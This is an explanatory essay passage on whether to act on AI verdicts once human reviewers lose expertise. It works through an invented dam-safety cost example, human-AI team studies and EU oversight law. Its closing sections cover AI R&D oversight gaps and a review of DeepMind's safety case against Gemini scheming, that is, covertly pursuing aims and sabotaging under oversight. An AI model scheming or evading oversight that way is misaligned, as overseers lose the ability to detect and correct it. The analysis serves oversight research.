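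| Borrow expertise | Ask engineers at an agency that still analyses dams by hand | Engineers who did not learn from the same AI |
| Object more readily | Investigate whenever a reviewer has any doubt | Money and expert time to follow up false alarms |
| Refuse | Drain the reservoir | Another source of water |

The agency can combine these options, but it should install the second piezometer before it lowers the water, because lowering the water may hide the leak. Most of the options require some knowledge of dams, though less than judging the whole report would.

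For AI systems that carry out actions themselves, Kasneci and Kasneci propose matching the check to the risk of the action. The system could take low-risk actions automatically, show a person the evidence and ask them to confirm medium-risk ones, and wait for independent verification before high-risk ones. The dam agency might let its AI order an extra reading without asking, but require a check that doesn't rely on the AI before keeping the reservoir full. Someone who understands dams has to sort the actions by risk. Marking an instrument as faulty could easily be classed as low-risk because it looks like routine maintenance, but in this year's report that mistake made a dangerous dam look safe.

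### The dam decision in numbers

Suppose that 1 percent of the AI's "safe" verdicts are wrong, which is the most that the record allows. If the agency relies on a wrong verdict, the dam fails and causes $10 billion of damage. Draining the reservoir costs $40 million and removes the risk. These figures are invented. If reviewers catch a share c of the wrong verdicts, the expected loss from relying on the AI, meaning the average over many such decisions, is

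0.01 × (1 − c) × $10 billion

| Who reviews the report | Wrong verdicts caught | Expected loss from relying | Cost of draining | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers in practice | 75% | $25 million | $40 million | Rely |
| Reviewers at the break-even point | 60% | $40 million | $40 million | Either |
| Reviewers out of practice | 21.5% | $78.5 million | $40 million | Drain |
| Nobody | 0% | $100 million | $40 million | Drain |

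The figures of 75 and 21.5 percent are the shares of errors that reviewers found in Gan and Gan's simulation when a weak and a strong checker, respectively, first failed. The AI, the dam and the report are the same in every row. Two agencies could therefore receive the same sixty-page report and both be right to make opposite decisions, because one of them still has people who would probably have noticed a mistake.

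### How easily the result changes

The calculation leaves out false alarms. Suppose reviewers also object to 5 percent of the correct "safe" verdicts, and the agency drains the reservoir every time they object. This adds about $2 million to the expected loss and raises the break-even point from 60 to about 62 percent. If the out-of-practice reviewers object more readily, as in Gan and Gan's example, they catch 50.6 percent of errors but wrongly flag 20 percent of correct verdicts. The expected loss then falls from about $81 million to about $58 million, including $8 million from false alarms, which is still more than the cost of draining the reservoir.

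The error rate matters much more. The calculation uses 1 percent, but that is the upper limit from 300 cases without an error, and the true rate is probably lower. A common way to estimate a rate from such a record is to add one imaginary error and one imaginary success, which gives 1 in 302, or about 0.33 percent. At that rate, the expected loss is about $26 million with the reviewers who are out of practice and $33 million with no reviewers. Relying on the AI would then be cheaper in every row of the table.

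An agency that makes hundreds of similar decisions could reasonably use the estimate, because its good and bad luck would tend to even out. For a single decision that could destroy a town, the upper limit is safer. The agency also has to decide which cases belong in the record. If only 15 of the 300 involved an odd piezometer reading like this year's, the upper limit for such readings is about 18 percent, and the estimate is 1 in 17, or about 6 percent. Even at 6 percent, the wrong verdicts that engineers miss in practice would leave an expected loss of about $147 million. The engineers would have to catch 93 percent of wrong verdicts to make relying on the AI cheaper than draining. Someone who didn't know that odd readings are harder than routine calculations would wrongly use all 300 cases and reach the opposite decision.

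The calculation also assumes that every dam the AI wrongly clears will fail. If only half of them fail before somebody discovers the leak, the expected losses halve to $12.5 million and about $39 million, and relying on the AI becomes slightly cheaper even with the out-of-practice reviewers. An agency with results this close to break-even shouldn't treat the calculation as decisive.

The decision also depends on who pays. If the agency bears the full cost of draining but only 30 percent of the damage from a breach, relying on the AI with the weaker reviewers costs the agency about $24 million, so its managers would keep the reservoir full even though draining is better for the region as a whole. Average costs also don't distinguish a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion from a certain loss of $100 million. A town cannot spread its losses over a hundred dams, so its residents may reasonably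 want a minimum standard of detection regardless of which option has the lower average cost.

Waiting can be better than either choice in the table. Suppose a second piezometer costs $200,000 and takes three months to give useful readings, and a dam with a hidden leak has a 2 percent chance of failing in any year. At the 1 percent error rate, keeping the reservoir full for those three months adds about $500,000 in expected loss. If the new instrument would reveal nine leaks in ten and wrongly indicate a leak at 5 percent of sound dams, the total expected loss is about $13 million, which is less than either the cost of draining or the expected loss with the practised engineers alone. This calculation assumes that all of the AI's wrong verdicts come from misread instruments, because a second piezometer would not help detect a type of failure missing from the report.

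### Whether anyone has to be able to check

Some writers hold that this kind of reliance is never safe without capable humans. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, says that overseers who can no longer do the work unaided only sign off on it. It calls for rules that require overseers to demonstrate they can override the system. But its own evidence shows that skill is not enough. It cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors around 55 percent of the time even though the information they needed was in front of them.

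The opposing view is that human review often makes a strong system worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. People with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

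The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI did, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One research team in the collection used the same experimental design for several tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate on each. Margondai and colleagues describe a similar result for doctors who used GPT-4 on diagnostic cases.

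| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing patients (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, a team that does better than its AI alone could start doing worse than the AI as its members lose expertise. The dam agency's engineers may once have been like the people in the bird experiment, and their successors may be more like those in the hotel review experiment. I infer this from comparing different tasks, since none of these experiments followed people as they lost a skill.

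The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most used simple systems. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review that AI agents keep up to date, covers mostly newer studies of generative AI and also finds that people with an AI did better than people alone, but not better than the stronger partner working alone. There may be more room for improvement than these averages suggest. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' review and found that most never told participants whether their answers had been right. Teamwork was better in the studies that did, though this evidence is tentative. The dam agency's reviewers rarely get such feedback either.

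A more important limitation for the dam agency is that overall accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the AI declares 10,000 dams safe and is wrong about 100 of them. Reviewers catch 75 of the wrong verdicts but also question 5 percent of the correct ones, which is 495 dams. The review lowers overall accuracy from 99 percent to 94.8 percent, but it also reduces the number of dangerous dams with full reservoirs from 100 to 25.

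Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection, in which people find inadequate output and decide whether to override it, from synergy, a more demanding goal in which people and AI together do better than either alone. The agency needs error detection but not synergy. It should therefore let reviewers stop a "safe" verdict but not overturn a warning, because a reviewer who dismisses a correct warning could cause the disaster the review is meant to prevent.

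Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, raises a different objection, about how requiring human review affects institutions. He surveyed 41 policy documents prescribing human oversight of government algorithms, for example when a judge consults a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. He concluded that most research shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. They make a flawed algorithm look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to the junior official who approved its output. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

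Green says that abandoning human oversight, and so leaving the decision to the AI, would be the wrong response. He wants an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve this before the agency adopts the system. The dam agency could supply such evidence from its tests with seeded errors. If its reviewers caught only 21.5 percent of them, the public would know that the reviewers' approval is weak evidence that the AI's answer is correct.

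Relying on an AI doesn't always require capable reviewers. If an AI factors a number, people can check the answer by multiplying the factors, without understanding how the AI found them. Even for the dam, relying on the AI without any reviewer would be cheaper than draining if fewer than 0.4 percent of its "safe" verdicts were wrong. But to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was that low, the agency would need about 750 verified cases like this one without an error, and people able to verify them. Similarly, researchers found that an AI sometimes does better alone, but they could establish this only because they knew the right answers. An agency with no experts and no other source of right answers can't tell whether its AI is stronger than its reviewers, so it can't use this finding to justify dismissing them.

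### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Gan and Gan explain, Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not specify how those people should stay competent, or how an organisation should verify that they could manage while an automated component was unavailable.

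Suppose a European dam agency appoints a senior engineer as overseer and later replaces her with a colleague who has the same licence but has only ever reviewed AI reports. If he can't recognise a misread piezometer, the agency has arguably failed to appoint somebody competent. But neither the agency nor a regulator is likely to find out unless the agency tests him. Margondai and colleagues recommend that regulators set measurable performance standards, such as detection rates, instead of only requiring organisations to fill the role. They note that another scholar has applied Green's criticism to Article 14.

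An amending law has also postponed these duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). An agency whose experts are about to retire could lose most of its capacity to verify answers before it has to name a competent overseer.

American policy relies on a similar safeguard. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a person in the loop is quickly becoming the default for government AI, in both the White House's policy framework and new state laws.

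### The same decision at AI companies

AI companies increasingly have to decide whether to act on work their own systems have done. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May. In September it added that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Neither figure shows how carefully people check the work or how many errors they miss.

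*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a company's AI development needs and how much it achieves. The paper distinguishes needed and achieved oversight from oversight capacity, which includes people's expertise, time and tools. A company may have the capacity and not use it, for instance because careful review is expensive.

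The gap can widen even while the AI improves. Suppose a company's programmers make 1,000 code changes a week, 2 percent of them contain a serious error, and reviewers read them all. An AI then makes 3,000 changes a week, and only 1 percent contain such an error. If reviewers still have time for only 1,000, about 20 of the 30 faulty changes enter the code unread each week. Chan and colleagues add that researchers who no longer work directly with the code may lose the detailed understanding they need to find errors in the changes they do read.

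Automation can also narrow the gap by freeing researchers from routine work, which gives them more time for review. AI systems leave detailed logs, companies can monitor them continuously in ways people would not accept, and AI tools may find errors more cheaply than people do. Chan and colleagues propose measures for tracking these effects but do not estimate the size of the gap at any company. The easiest oversight measures for companies to start with include how researchers spend their time and which high-stakes decisions involve AI. A retrospective study of how well oversight worked would take the most effort and come closest to testing verification capacity.

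In one public attempt to justify relying on human oversight, Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Part of the argument was that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled human employees from sabotaging a company. To cause severe harm under comparable oversight, an AI would therefore have to be as good at concealment as the best humans, and tests suggested that Gemini was not.

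*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepMind had asserted this premise about oversight without demonstrating it. The safety case labelled its support as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy. It did not specify who reviews the AI's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the system down. The reviewers also doubted that what works for overseeing employees would work for AI systems, which work faster, produce more than people can read and may all share the same fault. If an AI helps to write the software that monitors it, the oversight is no longer independent of that AI.

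The reviewers gave examples of ordinary oversight failing. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. These accidents show that a single harmful change can pass through normal controls even when nobody is hiding it, but they do not show how often oversight would miss deliberate sabotage.

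The review also has limits. The reviewers looked for reasons to reject the argument, had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy Gemini. The company had itself listed several of the weaknesses they discuss. Barrett and colleagues claim only that the published argument does not justify ruling out severe harm from Gemini, not that Gemini will cause it.

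A developer in this position has many of the same options as the dam agency. It can restrict what the AI may do without permission, bring in outside reviewers or postpone a deployment while it collects better evidence, though it may fall behind competitors while it waits. It can also test the premise about oversight directly by planting harmful changes in code its staff review and counting how many the staff find.
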